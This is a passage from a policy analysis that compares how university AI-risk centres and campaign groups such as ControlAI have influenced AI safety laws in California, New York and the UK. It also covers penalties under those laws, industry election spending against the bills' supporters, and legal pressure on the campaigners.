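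| RAISE, as first passed | Defined by computing | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced |
| RAISE, as amended | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum penalty for a first offence under SB 1047 would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. New York also cut its penalties to a tenth of the original amounts.

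New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Large developers have to register by 1 January, and the attorney general announced a special AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Academics' clearest influence on the RAISE Act was indirect. New York copied much of SB 53, and with it some of the Californian working group's recommendations. Legislators and campaigners in New York had wanted a stronger law, but the Act began as their bill, which Hochul then amended.

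### ControlAI in the UK Parliament

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. Its staff brief politicians individually and ask them to sign a statement. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the campaign had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, 93 from MPs and peers and 32 from members of the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians ControlAI met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. More than 10,000 emails from members of the public produced only five to ten signatures.

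The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. Members of a group that ControlAI staff founded wrote the assessment, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. The comparison also favours ControlAI in one respect, because most of the other campaigns counted only politicians at Westminster. On that basis ControlAI gained 5.8 supporters a month. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 3.7. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained 7.3 a month in 2011 and 2012, when the idea was already popular. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign collected 412 MPs' signatures in three and a half years, or almost ten a month, and ended with the Climate Change Act 2008.

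Politicians who sign ControlAI's statement commit to less than ControlAI wants. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and asks the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful systems. It does not ask for a ban, which some signatories may well oppose. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that ControlAI built support first and later began to argue for a ban.

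The campaign has led to some action in Parliament. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with advice from ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. The journalist Kamal Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that in July Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the effort to have the government formally recognise AI as a security threat.

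ControlAI has also presented its draft bill to the prime minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*. It is looking for an MP to introduce the bill as a private member's bill, though few of these become law without government help. By December 2026 the UK still had no binding law of the kind the signatories want.

One reason may be that ministers mostly hear from companies. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 officially recorded meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. According to the assessment, this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. But ministers decide whether the government introduces a bill.

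Since 2024, ControlAI has probably done more than any British university centre to make MPs discuss superintelligence. But its achievements are similar in kind to CSER's, since both have produced parliamentary events and a draft bill. ControlAI did this faster, but by then AI was constantly in the news.

### What campaigning has cost

Campaign groups have gained powerful opponents. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from converting to a more conventional business. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had earlier lobbied for SB 1047 at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. He said a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, among other things. The company said it had reason to ask whether Musk was funding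 or coordinating its critics. Encode had supported Musk's side in a court filing, but it denied that he was behind its work.

A small nonprofit may have to spend some of its campaign budget on lawyers. A university can more easily afford lawyers, but it may have more to lose from a dispute with a company that funds its research and employs its graduates. A state university also has to disclose many of its emails under public records laws, even if nobody sues.

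Election campaigns have been much more expensive. The largest contest involved Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, who ran for Congress in New York in 2026. Leading the Future, a network of committees that wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, Stan reports. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

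The committees became more cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone on contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. AI and cryptocurrency committees had backed the losing side in nine of them. Across the twelve races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

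These results are weak evidence of whether voters want AI laws, because Democrats did well that night and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. But even very large sums bought few victories, which suggests that a university gives up less than it might seem by staying out of elections.

Campaigners also face accusations about their funders. Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on condition that the money would not be spent on election campaigns, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the wider network. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get rules that would suit it. Anthropic's interest in the rules gives legislators a reason to want advice from people whom no AI company funds, though it does not make the rules bad. University centres can offer such advice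 only if they refuse money from AI companies.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the danger. It is too early to tell whether the case will succeed.

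Few universities would join such a suit. A university with a neutrality policy could hardly ask a judge to halt an industry, and a university without one would still have to justify the cost and the loss of research partnerships. American tax law would not be the main obstacle, because suing a company is not lobbying. University professors could help by giving expert evidence, which either side can request.

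### Dividing the credit

Some of the same people have been involved with both university centres and campaign groups. CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn is one of ControlAI's backers, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, was a visiting researcher at CSER in 2019 and provided a testimonial for Cambridge's case study. He later became a leading supporter of ControlAI's campaign. CSER may have helped to convince him years before ControlAI existed, or his work on nuclear weapons may have led to his interest in both.

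Cambridge also claims that CSER influenced the Future of Life Institute, citing a testimonial from the institute's president. If so, some of the credit for the institute's campaigns belongs to a university. Campaigners also rely on academics in more obvious ways. The first line of the statement that ControlAI asks politicians to sign cites the views of Nobel Prize winners and AI scientists.

A fair comparison would start with policies rather than organisations. A researcher could list every provision on catastrophic AI risk that legislators in California, New York and the UK have considered since 2023, including those that failed, and trace each through dated drafts, academic papers and company policies. Compulsory audits, for example, were in SB 1047 in 2024 and in SB 53 until September 2025, and a voluntary version returned in SB 813. The working group's report came in the middle of that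 sequence, so it cannot have originated the idea of audits, though it may have helped revive it.

An independent researcher would have to interview legislative staff to learn why a governor or minister agreed to something, because documents would not show it. The interviews would have to include staff who worked for opponents of the bills, and the researcher would need to ask where each idea came from before mentioning any organisation. The staff would have less reason to flatter anyone than people who write testimonials do.

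The comparison would also have to account for staff time and ambition. ControlAI used about three full-time advisers for its work in Parliament, but nobody has published how much staff time CSER spent on its parliamentary group. Counting successes would favour groups that ask for less, because a campaign for a ban will fail more often than a proposal for companies to publish their safety plans.

Even a careful study would have few independent cases. New York had no governor's panel of academics, but its law is largely a copy of California's, so it is a weak test of what campaigners and legislators can do without one. Other states may copy both laws. The best evidence might come from states where only one kind of organisation has been active, provided the study includes those that passed no law.
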